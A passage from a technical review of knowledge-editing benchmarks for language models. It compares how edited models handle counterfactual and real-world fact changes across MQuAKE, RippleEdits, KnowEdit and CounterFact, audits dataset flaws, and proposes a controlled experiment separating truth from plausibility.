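Zhong and colleagues ran their experiments on the 3,000-question subset to save computation, and most later studies did the same. The temporal questions are shorter than those in this subset and involve fewer edits. About 76% of them have two hops, compared with a third of the counterfactual questions.

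The 1,868 temporal questions also repeat the same few changes. When *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* took 100 of them at random, the edits in those 100 also applied to 1,421 of the other 1,768. A method can therefore raise its overall score by doing well on a few offices.

### The scores from 2023

In their main test, Zhong and colleagues applied the edits to GPT-J one question at a time, then asked it about the single facts and the whole chain. They asked the chained question with and without chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning steps before answering. MeLLo always works in written steps, so its scores are best compared with the chain-of-thought results.

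In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage for counterfactual edits and the second is the percentage for real changes.

| Method | Edit success | Instance-wise accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (original questions and answers) | – | – | 43.4 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 46.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 44.1 / 19.5 | 24.1 / 19.0 | 1.6 / 0.0 | 1.9 / 0.2 |
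| MEND | 72.8 / 99.0 | 59.6 / 98.5 | 9.2 / 16.0 | 11.5 / 38.2 |
| ROME | 90.8 / 100.0 | 86.7 / 97.7 | 7.6 / 0.3 | 18.1 / 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 / 100.0 | 94.0 / 98.9 | 8.1 / 0.3 | 12.3 / 4.8 |
| MeLLo | – | – | – | 20.3 / 85.9 |

Loading the edits for many questions together lowered the scores further. With all the edits loaded and chain-of-thought prompting, MEND scored 3.5% on counterfactual edits and 4.6% on real changes, MEMIT scored 1.8% and 0.0%, and MeLLo scored 9.8% and 30.7%. As before, MEND and MeLLo did better on real changes, and MEMIT did better on counterfactual edits.

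Direct recall was better on real changes than on counterfactual ones by 26 percentage points for MEND, 9 for ROME and 3 for MEMIT, but it was worse for plain fine-tuning. MEND's larger gain is consistent with a target's starting probability mattering more to MEND, which makes only one adjustment per edit. The real changes may also have been easier to install because they all concern public offices and come one at a time.

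After ROME's edits, GPT-J answered 7.6% of the counterfactual multi-hop questions correctly but only 0.3% of the temporal ones, which involve real changes. MEMIT's scores were almost the same. The low temporal scores are surprising because those questions were shorter and the edited models recalled nearly all the separate facts behind them. With ROME, GPT-J passed the single-fact test on 97.7% of temporal questions. MEND, by contrast, did better on the temporal questions, at 16.0% against 9.2%, and so did MeLLo, by a very wide margin.

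Chain of thought raised the score of every edited model but reversed none of these gaps. The gaps also weren't explained by the unedited model's different scores on the two sets of questions. With chain of thought, GPT-J edited by MEND kept 82% of its original score on the temporal questions and 27% on the counterfactual ones, while GPT-J edited by ROME kept 24% and 43%. Even in these first results, then, the direction of the gap depended on the editing method, and true or plausible facts were not consistently easier to reason with across the four methods.

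Edited models scored higher with chain of thought, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that these models benefit from recalling each fact explicitly and struggle to use it internally. ROME's temporal score supports this conclusion. It rose from 0.3% to 11.3% when the model wrote out its steps.

### Why MEND and MeLLo did better on real changes

MEND's score of 38.2% on real changes surprised Zhong and colleagues, who suggest that MEND may be particularly good at editing certain relations, such as head of state. Their main results can't separate this from an effect of plausibility, but counterfactual edits to the same relations would help. The relation would explain the score if MEND also did well when the new head of state was someone absurd, while plausibility would be the better explanation if it did well only with believable successors. Because of the repetition in MQuAKE-T, a few offices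 that MEND edits well would be enough to produce the result.

MeLLo's gap shrank when Zhong and colleagues replaced GPT-J with GPT-3, a much larger model. The counterfactual score rose from 20.3% to 68.7%, and the temporal score from 85.9% to 91.1%. The counterfactual questions are longer and require the model to apply more edits in the right places, so GPT-J's difficulty with long questions may account for a good part of its 66-point gap. GPT-3 may also be better at accepting a stored fact that contradicts its own answer, so some of the gap could still come from plausibility.

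Contamination complicates the temporal scores. It led Zhong and colleagues to leave Vicuna-7B, a more recent model than GPT-J, out of their tests of weight editing on MQuAKE-T, but they did report MeLLo's results with Vicuna on the same questions. The comparison with GPT-J suggests that they were right to worry:

| Edits in MeLLo's store | GPT-J | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One temporal question's edit | 85.9% | 84.4% |
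| All 1,868 temporal questions' edits | 30.7% | 51.3% |
| One counterfactual question's edits | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| All 3,000 counterfactual questions' edits | 9.8% | 10.2% |

The two models perform equally well except when MeLLo has to search a large store of real changes, where Vicuna does better. In a large store, retrieval more often returns the wrong edit, and the model then has to rely on its own memory. This never helps with counterfactual facts, but Vicuna may already have learned the real changes. Contamination would produce exactly this pattern, though Vicuna could also have some other advantage on temporal questions.

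### Edits that spoil other questions' answers

Each question in MQuAKE has an answer key that reflects only that question's edits. When researchers load the edits for many questions together, one question's edits can change a fact that is unedited in another question's key.

*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* gives an example of one question's edit changing the correct answer to another question. The first question asks who created the official language of the city where Matti Vanhanen, a former Finnish prime minister, worked. The dataset changes Helsinki's official language to Black Speech, so the answer is Tolkien. The second question asks the same about the city where Housemarque, a video game studio, has its headquarters. That city is also Helsinki, but this question's edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, so the expected answer is Shakespeare. A model that has taken in both edits should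 reason from Housemarque to Helsinki to Black Speech to Tolkien, and the test will mark this answer wrong.

*DeepEdit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a method for checking each reasoning step against the new facts, reports how often this happens. With the edits for all 3,000 questions loaded, conflicts invalidated the answers to 998 of them. The paper removes these questions and calls the remaining set MQuAKE-2002.

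The conflicts lowered the scores of strong methods most, which made the gap between strong and weak methods look smaller than it was. With all edits loaded, GPT-3.5 using DeepEdit scored 38.0% on the original subset and 53.7% on the cleaned one. Llama 2 edited with MEMIT rose only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because a model that fails to apply most edits has few correct answers to lose to the conflicts.

In any study that loaded all the edits together, these conflicts also made real edits look easier than they were compared with counterfactual ones. The audit found only one question in MQuAKE-T with such a conflict when all its edits are loaded. A perfect editor could therefore score close to 100% on the temporal questions but only about 67% on the counterfactual ones, unless some spoiled answers happened to match. The number of spoiled counterfactual answers falls to 265 when a study edits 1,000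 questions together, to 14 with 100, and to zero with one at a time, so conflicts cannot explain the main 2023 results.

### Questions with a missing link

Another fault does affect the results for single questions. ChatGPT sometimes left out part of the chain when it wrote the questions. One chain runs from Albert Mohler, an American theologian, to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but all three wordings ask only about Mohler's own religion, as in "Which religion does Albert Mohler follow?" An edit that gives him a different employer therefore changes the answer key without changing the correct answer to the question as written.

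*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* found 672 questions like this (22%) in the counterfactual subset and 233 (12%) in MQuAKE-T. This again lowers counterfactual scores more than temporal ones. The difference is at most about ten percentage points, far too small to explain MeLLo's gap. It also makes the poor temporal results of ROME and MEMIT harder to explain, since those methods did worse on the set with fewer faulty questions.

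Multi-hop accuracy can also include answers that are right by luck. *PokeMQA* describes a model that is asked which continent Lionel Messi's football club is in and reaches the expected answer by combining an outdated fact with one that doesn't exist. Lucky answers are especially likely on questions about continents, which have only a handful of possible answers.

The audit found that if a study also scores unedited questions, the answer keys for 67% of the counterfactual subset and 76% of MQuAKE-T are wrong after edits to 100 questions. For example, if an edit for one question makes Kamal Haasan an American citizen, the key for an unedited question about the continent of his country is still "Asia". The original experiments scored only edited questions, so this fault did not affect them. The auditors argue that studies should score both kinds, because most facts a deployed model needs are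 unedited. The audit's other findings are minor, such as a conflict over whether Nintendo or Fiat makes the Ford Mustang, and four duplicate questions in each set.

### The corrected versions

In September 2024 the original MQuAKE team released a corrected subset, MQuAKE-CF-3k-v2. According to *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, the new subset removes the conflicts between edited questions but still has 633 questions with missing information and 17 duplicates. The balance of question lengths also changed, with 729 four-hop questions instead of 1,000. *CaKE* (2025) tests its editing method on both the old and new subsets, so readers need to check which version a published score refers to.

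The audit's team also had a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, rewrite all the questions. For each question, their software hides any edits from other questions that would conflict with its answer key. This works only for methods that store edits as text, because the software can't hide an edit that is already in a model's weights. For weight-editing methods, the team selected 6,334 questions from the full MQuAKE-CF whose edits never conflict. ROME still scored below 1% on these with every model they tried, even when they applied the edits for only 100 questions, so faulty answer keys were not the main reason for its failures.

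To measure the effect of the corrections, the team used GWalk, their own method, with Llama 3.1 8B. With all 3,000 questions edited, it scored 39.6% on the original counterfactual subset. Removing the conflicts alone raised this to 71.4%, and fixing everything else added almost nothing. Their corrected sets also allow a cleaner comparison of counterfactual and real edits, with all edits loaded:

| Method and model | Counterfactual | Real changes |
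|---|---|---|
| MeLLo, Vicuna-7B (version 1.5) | 6.8% | 44.4% |
| MeLLo, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 47.8% |
| GWalk, Vicuna-7B (version 1.5) | 66.3% | 54.9% |
| GWalk, Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| GWalk, Llama 3 8B | 70.6% | 84.0% |
| GWalk, Qwen2.5 7B | 66.7% | 86.3% |

MeLLo still does much better on real changes, but GWalk's results depend on the model. GWalk stores the edits as triples and looks them up by subject and relation. When it finds a match, it automatically replaces the model's answer with the stored object, so the edit's plausibility should make no difference at that step. Yet GWalk scores 11 points higher on counterfactual edits with Vicuna and 20 points higher on real changes with Qwen2.5. Gaps this large must come largely from other sources, such as the length of the questions, the unedited facts the model has to recall, and what newer models had already learned about the real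 changes.

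## Later comparisons of counterfactual and temporal edits

The 2023 results on MQuAKE showed no consistent advantage for real changes over counterfactual edits. In May 2026, however, Mao and colleagues reported in EditRisk-Bench that edited models answered more multi-hop questions correctly after real changes, with every model and method they tried. They attribute this difference to plausibility, but their scores on direct questions don't show the same pattern, and MQuAKE's two halves differ in other ways that could produce the gap. RippleEdits and KnowEdit, two other benchmarks that pair recent facts with false ones, give mixed results.

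### Scores from EditRisk-Bench

Mao and colleagues applied ROME and IKE to five open models. They took the counterfactual edits from the corrected MQuAKE subset of 3,000 questions and the real changes from MQuAKE-T. Each cell below shows the percentage for counterfactual edits, then the percentage for real changes.

| Model | ROME: edit success | ROME: multi-hop | IKE: edit success | IKE: multi-hop |
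|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 95.4 / 100 | 16.7 / 42.4 | 98.6 / 100 | 36.6 / 66.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.5 / 100 | 22.9 / 55.0 | 72.0 / 68.6 | 42.9 / 65.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 / 100 | 21.0 / 45.6 | 55.9 / 54.7 | 30.1 / 54.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.1 / 57.3 | 24.3 / 49.8 | 58.3 / 39.0 | 33.8 / 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.9 / 100 | 18.3 / 43.8 | 66.2 / 55.0 | 46.5 / 55.5 |
| Mean | 96.0 / 91.5 | 20.6 / 47.3 | 70.2 / 63.5 | 38.0 / 56.2 |

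Multi-hop accuracy is higher for real changes than for counterfactual ones in all ten pairings of method and model, by between 5 points (IKE on Mistral) and 32 points (ROME on Llama 2). With fine-tuning, it is higher for real changes on all five models, with a mean of 56.2% compared with 27.2% for counterfactual changes. Instance-wise accuracy, which Mao and colleagues average over the single facts in a chain, is also higher for real changes in all ten pairings.

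They conclude that "the plausibility of edited knowledge, rather than only its correctness, is a key factor" in whether malicious edits succeed. They also write that models are more likely to accept facts that look like real-world updates.

If that were so, edit success should rise too, but it mostly doesn't. Under IKE it falls on every model except GPT-2 XL, which was already close to 100%. IKE ought to be a good test of acceptance, because the model must follow either the statement in its prompt or its own memory. Under ROME, four of the five models score between 95% and 100% on both kinds of edit, which leaves little room for a difference, while Mistral drops from 86.1% on counterfactual edits to 57.3% on real changes. Mistral can learn the real changes, since fine-tuning gives it an edit success of 93.7% on them, compared with 61.5% on counterfactual edits. Of the three methods, only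 fine-tuning has a higher mean edit success on real changes.

Accepting a fact and reasoning with it are different things, so a model might state plausible facts no more often than counterfactual ones but combine them more easily with other facts. Some of the scores make that conclusion hard to rely on. Each temporal question depends on a single edit, so a model that can't state the edited fact should seldom get the whole chain right. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 stated the edited fact in 55.1% of cases and averaged 28.3% on the single facts behind the questions, yet it answered 61.6% of the multi-hop questions correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3 were 63.3%, 47.1% and 72.7%. MQuAKE's rule of accepting one right answer out of three explains a little of the gap, but many of these correct answers probably came from training memory, guesswork, lenient scoring or something else other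 than the edit.

The counterfactual scores are also inconsistent. On average, 71% of the facts in a counterfactual chain are edited, so a model that recalls every edit should average at least 71% on the single facts. Llama 3 edited with ROME has an edit success of 100% but an instance-wise accuracy of 59.4%. A likely reason is that the questions are worded differently in the two tests, and ROME's edits don't always carry over from one wording to the other.

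### What else differs between the two halves

Counterfactual questions tend to have more hops than temporal ones. Using GPT-J with chain of thought on the corrected subset, Zhong and colleagues found that ROME's accuracy was 37.3% on two-hop questions, 10.0% on three-hop questions and 7.7% on four-hop questions. Only 38% of the questions in that subset have two hops, compared with 76% in MQuAKE-T. If we weight ROME's three scores by MQuAKE-T's mix of lengths, its counterfactual accuracy rises from 19.9% to about 31%. The same calculation adds 7 points for MEMIT and almost nothing for MEND, which did badly at every length. ROME's gap between the two kinds of edit in EditRisk-Bench is 27 points, so length could explain around 40% of it if the models tested there lose accuracy on longer questions as GPT-J did.

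Counterfactual questions also involve more edits. ROME scored 23.7% on questions with one edit, 26.5% with two, 8.2% with three and 5.0% with four. A question with three or four edits has at least three hops, so the effects of more edits and more hops overlap, and we can't simply add them.

The two kinds of edit also differ in their relations: temporal edits always introduce a new office holder, whereas counterfactual edits also change languages, religions, cities and continents. This may affect where the edited fact sits in the chain. In "Who is the head of state of the country where this actor is a citizen?", the edited fact comes last, so IKE's prompt contains the answer and the model only has to work out that the question is about that country. In "Who is married to the British prime minister?", the edited fact comes first, and the model has to find another fact that the prompt doesn't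 contain. Changes of office suit the first, easier kind of question. Counting each kind in both halves would show how much this matters.

Some old facts are also much more firmly established than others. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that for 38.4% of the edits in MQuAKE's counterfactual half, at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles mention both the edit's subject and its original object. One of these edits moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, which conflicts with a great deal of other knowledge. It is unclear, for example, what the edited model should say about the British teams when asked which countries are likely to win the 2028 European football championship. After Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on counterfactual edits to such well-documented facts, it answered only 17.9% of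 questions about related facts correctly. Showing that the conflict caused the failures would require comparing this score with the model's score after edits to less well-documented facts. But the United Kingdom example does show that the fact being replaced, and not only the new one, can make an edit difficult. A prime minister's name may also appear in thousands of articles, but those articles describe someone who will have a successor, so replacing the name may conflict less with what the model knows.

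Contamination is a concern for four of the five models, which came out after April 2023, the date of the later Wikidata copy behind MQuAKE-T. GPT-2 XL can't have learned the real changes in training, because it dates from 2019. (An appendix lists it as "GPT2-XL-6B", although GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters. If the model was really GPT-J, it is also too old.) Its gap is 26 points with ROME and 30 with IKE, compared with means of 27 and 15 for the other four models. So contamination can't be the main explanation for the gap, although it may raise individual scores.

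### Missing baselines and lenient scoring

The comparison gives no scores for the unedited models, but Mao and colleagues report them elsewhere in the paper for the counterfactual half, presumably by checking the unedited models' answers against the edited ones. Across the five models, mean multi-hop accuracy rose from 18.3% to 20.6% with ROME and from 17.2% to 38.0% with IKE. Nearly all of ROME's accuracy in the table was therefore present before the edits.

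We need the same figures for the real changes. ROME's 47.3% would be impressive if the unedited models scored 10%, but would mean little if they scored 45%.

The counterfactual baselines are also strangely high. On direct questions, the unedited models scored about 25% for the counterfactual objects, even though MQuAKE draws these at random and they are nearly always false. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unedited Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models gave the false object in 0.24% to 0.36% of cases on the counterfactual part of KnowEdit, which is much closer to what one would expect.

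One possible reason for the difference is that teacher forcing gives models partial credit. Answers with several tokens give them more chances to earn it, and temporal edits always introduce a person's name. If EditRisk-Bench used this scoring, part of the gap between the two halves could come from the form of the answers.

The 2023 results are another reason to doubt the scoring. Even with chain of thought, GPT-J edited with ROME scored only 11.3% on the temporal questions, while GPT-2 XL scored 42.4% in EditRisk-Bench. A smaller, older model is unlikely to use the same edits so much better, so the two studies probably measured different things.

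Even with perfect scoring and full baselines, the comparison couldn't separate plausibility from truth, because the temporal edits are both plausible and true. EditRisk-Bench classes them as "temporal misinformation", but they insert the correct name of a new office holder. The comparison includes no set of plausible falsehoods, which a malicious editor would most want to use. The result could therefore mean that models reason better with plausible facts, with true facts, or on short questions about politicians.

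### RippleEdits: real facts against two kinds of false ones

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits, which has three parts:

- The recent part has 2,000 facts that entered Wikidata after July 2022.
- The random part has 1,000 false facts, mostly about obscure subjects.
- The popular part has 1,000 false facts about subjects with heavily visited Wikipedia pages.

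To make a false fact, Cohen and colleagues replaced the object with one from another triple with the same relation. A person's spouse becomes another person, and a country's capital becomes another city. The sentence still makes sense, but the claim need not be plausible. In one example, the wife of Bill Gates becomes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, an Italian noblewoman who died long before he was born.

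Three of the benchmark's tests involve reasoning. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, a logical test checks a consequence that follows by rule, such as that Prince is now this person's sibling. In a forward test, the model must give a fact about the new object, such as the profession of Prince's sibling. In a backward test, the question identifies the subject indirectly, for example by asking for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. The edited fact is then the last step, so its object is the answer.

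*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) gives results for ten pairings of a model with an editing method. They cover ROME, MEMIT, MEND and ICE, a simple form of in-context editing that begins the prompt with "Imagine that". Averaging over the ten pairings gives:

| Test | Recent (true) | Random (false) | Popular (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | 28.9% | 61.6% | 23.5% |
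| Forward two-hop | 46.0% | 48.7% | 52.3% |
| Backward two-hop | 57.0% | 53.9% | 32.4% |

The recent facts, which are true, have no general advantage here. On the logical test, the random false facts scored higher in all ten pairings of model and method. On the forward test, the recent facts have the lowest average, but only because of one odd result. GPT-NeoX with ICE scored 29.0% on recent facts, 90.0% on random ones and 92.4% on popular ones. Without that pairing, the averages are 47.9% for recent facts, 44.1% for random ones and 47.8% for popular ones.

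The backward test favours the true facts, but the two sets of false facts, random and popular, differ from each other much more than the recent facts differ from the random ones. Cohen and colleagues chose the new objects for both false sets in the same way, but the popular subjects are much better known. Their Wikipedia pages get about 7,400 views a day on average, compared with 68 for random subjects and 190 for recent ones. The fairest comparison for the recent facts is therefore with the random ones, and the gap between them on the backward test is only three points.

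Many of the recent edits also add a fact where the model had none, while the false edits usually replace something the model already has. Adding a fact may be easier, whether or not it is plausible, because there is no old answer to override. Some of the recent facts may also have been in the model's training data already, since Cohen and colleagues selected facts by when they entered Wikidata, which can be years after they became true.

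RippleEdits provides little evidence about uptake, because it scores the consequences of an edit only if the model first states the new fact. Cohen and colleagues do report how many edits passed this check. For GPT-J, the averages across methods were 801 recent edits, which are real facts, and 717 random and 760 popular edits, which are false. If they tried all 2,000 recent edits, GPT-J adopted the real facts much less often than the false ones. If they tried 1,000 edits from each part of the dataset, it adopted the real facts more often, as did the other four models. The second reading is more likely, because the highest count for any part and model is 989.

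Later studies have not compared the parts of RippleEdits again. *SUIT* (2025) and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) both ran the benchmark with newer models, but each used 100 edits, all from the popular part. All three methods in *SUIT* scored zero on the backward test, whereas MEMIT scored between 21% and 24% in the original study, so the experimental set-up can evidently change these scores a great deal.

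### KnowEdit: the answer depends on the model

KnowEdit, a collection of test sets from *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), includes one set of recent Wikidata facts and one set of counterfactual ones. *Learning to Edit* (2024) tested nine methods on both sets with two models. The table shows portability, first for recent facts and then for counterfactual ones. In KnowEdit, portability covers reasoning questions as well as aliases and other consequences of the edit. SERAC stores edits outside the model and uses an extra trained model to apply them.

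| Method | Llama 2 Chat 7B | Qwen Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.5 / 38.7 | 50.8 / 40.6 |
| MEMIT | 37.9 / 40.1 | 49.4 / 34.5 |
| MEND | 50.1 / 57.5 | 57.9 / 53.0 |
| ICE | 36.9 / 45.3 | 58.2 / 53.8 |
| SERAC | 63.5 / 76.1 | 67.2 / 79.3 |
| Mean of all nine methods | 51.6 / 54.3 | 57.5 / 51.6 |

With Llama 2, seven of the nine methods did better on the counterfactual facts, while with Qwen, eight did better on the recent ones. The edits were the same, so the difference must come from the models or from how the methods work on them. Qwen's training data may have included more of the recent facts, or those facts may have been more plausible to Qwen than to Llama 2. Scores for the unedited models on both sets would help to separate these explanations.

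*Everything is Editable* (2024) also covers both sets, and seven of its nine methods again did better on the counterfactual one. This confirmation is only partly independent, because its scores for SERAC and ICE are identical to those for Llama 2 in the table. The other scores differ widely. For example, ROME's portability on recent facts is 55.3% in *Everything is Editable* and 37.5% in *Learning to Edit*. ROME's scores on recent and counterfactual facts are about one point apart in both papers, so the implementation matters far more here than the choice of facts.

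A rerun from 2025 points the other way. In *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025), Llama 2 received the edits one after another and kept them all. The paper reports these scores, with recent facts first again:

| Method | Edit success | Portability |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 92.0 / 78.0 | 47.0 / 42.7 |
| IKE | 85.0 / 85.7 | 57.3 / 60.6 |
| EREN (stores edits as notes for the model to read) | 44.4 / 25.6 | 38.5 / 25.4 |
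| WISE | 80.1 / 72.9 | 53.2 / 50.7 |

Three of the four methods did better on recent facts, on both measures. SERAC's portability was 4 points higher for recent facts here, whereas it was nearly 13 points higher for counterfactual facts when Llama 2 received one edit at a time. Perhaps plausible edits are more likely to keep working when many edits interfere with one another. The edits in one set may also resemble one another more than those in the other, which would make it easier to retrieve the wrong one.

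IKE is the only method in this rerun that also appears in the EditRisk-Bench comparison, and its edit success is nearly the same on both sets. This result doesn't support the idea that models accept plausible statements in a prompt more readily, but it doesn't refute it either, because the counterfactual set mixes plausible and implausible claims.

### Benchmarks with real updates but no matching falsehoods

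Several other benchmarks contain real updates but no comparable false edits, so they can't be used to measure the effect of truth or plausibility. The largest is WikiBigEdit, which *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes as a chronological stream of changes between copies of Wikidata, with over 500,000 question-and-answer pairs, some of them multi-hop. WikiFactDiff also collects changes in Wikidata. AKEW, a benchmark for edits written as ordinary text, has both real-world updates and counterfactual parts, but researchers don't always use them together. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested ManiEdit on the two counterfactual parts, which come from CounterFact and MQuAKE.

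Zheng and colleagues use fictional events instead of real updates. Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, describes events from 2030 to 2035, such as elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. A language model wrote the events using real Wikidata entries as a pattern, and human checkers corrected about 35% of the entities, for example where a typhoon's severity didn't match its wind speed. The benchmark therefore contains many plausible facts that cannot have appeared in any model's training data and that conflict with very little a model has learned. Only 0.4% of the entity pairs they checked appear together in 1,000 or more Wikipedia articles.

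These facts were plausible but still hard to use. Zheng and colleagues tried several methods, including MeLLo, that look up relevant facts and put them in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 17.1% accuracy and declined to answer 72.5% of the time, even when it had the facts it needed. The dates may explain the refusals, because chat models often decline to discuss future events. Without a matching set of absurd events, we can't tell whether plausibility helped.

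### A comparison that would separate the factors

A better experiment would start from real changes that happened after a model's training cutoff. For each change, researchers would prepare two false alternatives with the same subject and relation, one plausible and one implausible. They would then edit three fresh copies of the model, one with each version. For a model whose training text ends in early 2022, the edits to the British prime minister might be:

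| Version | New prime minister | Status in April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | Rishi Sunak | True and plausible |
| Plausible alternative | Jeremy Hunt, another senior Conservative | False but plausible |
| Implausible alternative | James Watt, the eighteenth-century engineer | False and implausible |

All three edits replace the same old answer, Boris Johnson, so each competes with the same memorized fact. Each question has one edit, the same number of hops and the same wording.

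The plausible alternative should have about the same prior probability as the real change. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) uses a version of the zsRE dataset whose false answers come from the top predictions of a small language model, while CounterFact uses answers that start with low scores. Researchers could choose plausible alternatives the first way and implausible ones the second, using probabilities from the model they plan to edit.

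Let $T$, $P$ and $I$ be the scores for the true, plausible and implausible versions, with a subscript 0 before the edit and 1 after it. The two effects are then

$$\text{truth} = (T_1 - T_0) - (P_1 - P_0)$$

$$\text{plausibility} = (P_1 - P_0) - (I_1 - I_0)$$

Subtracting the baselines avoids crediting an edit for answers the model would have given anyway. Researchers should also report the raw scores, because a version with a high baseline has less room to improve.

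With good matching, the effect of truth should be close to zero. If it were clearly above zero, the most likely explanations would be that the training data included the change after all, or that prior probability doesn't fully capture how well a fact fits with the rest of the model's knowledge. The effect of plausibility is harder to predict. It could be small for edit success and large for multi-hop accuracy, as Mao and colleagues' results would suggest if plausibility alone explained them.

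A multi-hop question can show whether an edit worked only if the edit changes its answer. Johnson, Sunak and Hunt all studied at Oxford, so asking which university the prime minister attended would not distinguish them. The model must also know the next fact in each chain equally well. It may know far more about James Watt than about Jeremy Hunt, which would give the implausible version an advantage unrelated to the edit. One solution is to ask the unedited model about each person directly and keep only the questions it can answer for all three.

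The experiment also needs many separate changes, which WikiBigEdit could supply. MQuAKE-T is less suitable because it relies heavily on a few offices. With 1,000 changes, if the two versions led to different results in 30% of cases, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 percentage points. That is small enough to detect an effect of four or five points, which is much smaller than the gaps in EditRisk-Bench.

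Surprising real changes would fill the remaining combination, true but implausible. If models handle a surprising truth as badly as an equally surprising falsehood, then the difficulty comes from implausibility rather than falsehood. Researchers could run a smaller version of the experiment with existing materials. GPT-J is too old to have learned the changes in MQuAKE-T, so they would only need to write two false successors for each office and rerun the edits.

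## Correlations between a fact's prior probability and edit success

The benchmarks compared so far take their true facts from one source and their false facts from another, so the two sets differ in many ways besides truth. An alternative is to use a single set of false facts and check whether those to which the unedited model assigned a higher probability were easier to install. Differences in truth then can't affect the result. Ge and colleagues did this in 2024, mainly with CounterFact. They found that targets that were less probable before an edit tended to be less probable afterwards, but the strength of this relationship varied enormously between methods and models.

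### Why CounterFact uses improbable targets

CounterFact uses improbable targets because Hase and colleagues had pointed out in 2021 that tests with likely targets make editing look too easy. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) shows how serious this problem can be. In a sample of 100 zsRE edits that insert a true fact, Llama-2-7b-chat gave the new fact before the edit in 58% of cases and GPT-J in 38%. For a sample of CounterFact edits, the figures were 2% and 0%.

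Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records starts from a true triple. Meng and colleagues replaced its object with one drawn by weighted random sampling from the objects that go with the same relation, which number 60 on average. This presumably explains the low starting scores, since most alternatives to a true answer are improbable. The dataset should contain few outright category errors, because a city, for example, can only be replaced by another city. It still mixes believable falsehoods with odd ones, which gives researchers a range of starting probabilities to study.

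### Perplexingness before the edit, ineffectiveness after it

Ge and colleagues call a new fact "perplexing" if the unedited model gives it a low probability, and an edit "ineffective" if the edited model still does:

$$\text{perplexingness} = -\log P_{\text{before}}(o^* \mid s, r)$$

$$\text{ineffectiveness} = -\log P_{\text{after}}(o^* \mid s, r)$$

In both cases, a higher value means a lower probability.

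They applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The four editing methods were single-layer fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The table shows the correlation between perplexingness and ineffectiveness. The percentage in brackets is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in ineffectiveness that perplexingness accounts for.

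| Model | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 (23%) | 0.24 (6%) | 0.29 (8%) | 0.64 (41%) |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 (2%) | 0.32 (10%) | 0.26 (7%) | 0.49 (24%) |
| GPT-J | 0.20 (4%) | 0.20 (4%) | 0.06 (0.4%) | 0.08 (0.6%) |

All twelve correlations are positive and statistically significant, but with 2,000 facts even a correlation of 0.05 would be significant. The median share of variation explained is 6%. Ge and colleagues describe the resistance of perplexing facts as a fundamental challenge for knowledge editing, which seems too strong when most of the correlations leave over 90% of the variation unexplained.

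MEMIT's higher correlations on the two GPT-2 models are consistent with how it edits. Unlike ROME, it doesn't fully close the gap to the new value, so an improbable target should keep more of its initial disadvantage.

On GPT-J, the correlations for both methods almost vanish. Ge and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may have a unique mechanism for storing such knowledge. The ceiling effect is a simpler explanation. When Meng and colleagues used ROME on GPT-J, the new object was on average 99.4 percentage points more probable than the old one after the edit, so there was little variation for perplexingness to explain.

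Ge and colleagues also found no significant relationship between the probability of the old fact and the outcome of the edit, though they give no figures. However, few of CounterFact's original facts were well established in these models. Before any editing, the true object was on average only 4.8 percentage points more probable than the false one in GPT-2 XL, and 7.2 points in GPT-J. CounterFact is therefore poorly suited to testing whether well-established facts are harder to replace.

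### HierarchyData: cats as plants

To study edits that contradict what a model has learned more strongly, Ge and colleagues built HierarchyData from 99 chains of categories, such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. Each chain provides a specific edit, such as "a British Shorthair is a dog", and an abstract edit, such as "a cat is a plant". On average, all three models assigned lower probabilities to the abstract falsehoods than to the specific ones.

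Across the 198 edits, the correlations between perplexingness and ineffectiveness were:

| Model | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.89 (80%) | 0.89 (78%) | 0.17 (3%) | 0.58 (33%) |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.86 (74%) | 0.86 (73%) | 0.15 (2%) | 0.38 (15%) |
| GPT-J | 0.45 (21%) | 0.76 (57%) | 0.08 (0.6%) | −0.02 (0.0%) |

A target's starting probability largely determined its probability after editing with fine-tuning or LoRA. It made little difference with ROME, and on GPT-J neither ROME nor MEMIT showed a significant relationship between the two.

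The abstract edits started from lower probabilities and, as expected, were less effective with MEMIT on both GPT-2 models and with ROME on GPT-2 XL. Ge and colleagues suggest that abstract facts are harder to edit because a change to "cat" implies a change to every breed of cat, which the editing methods don't make.

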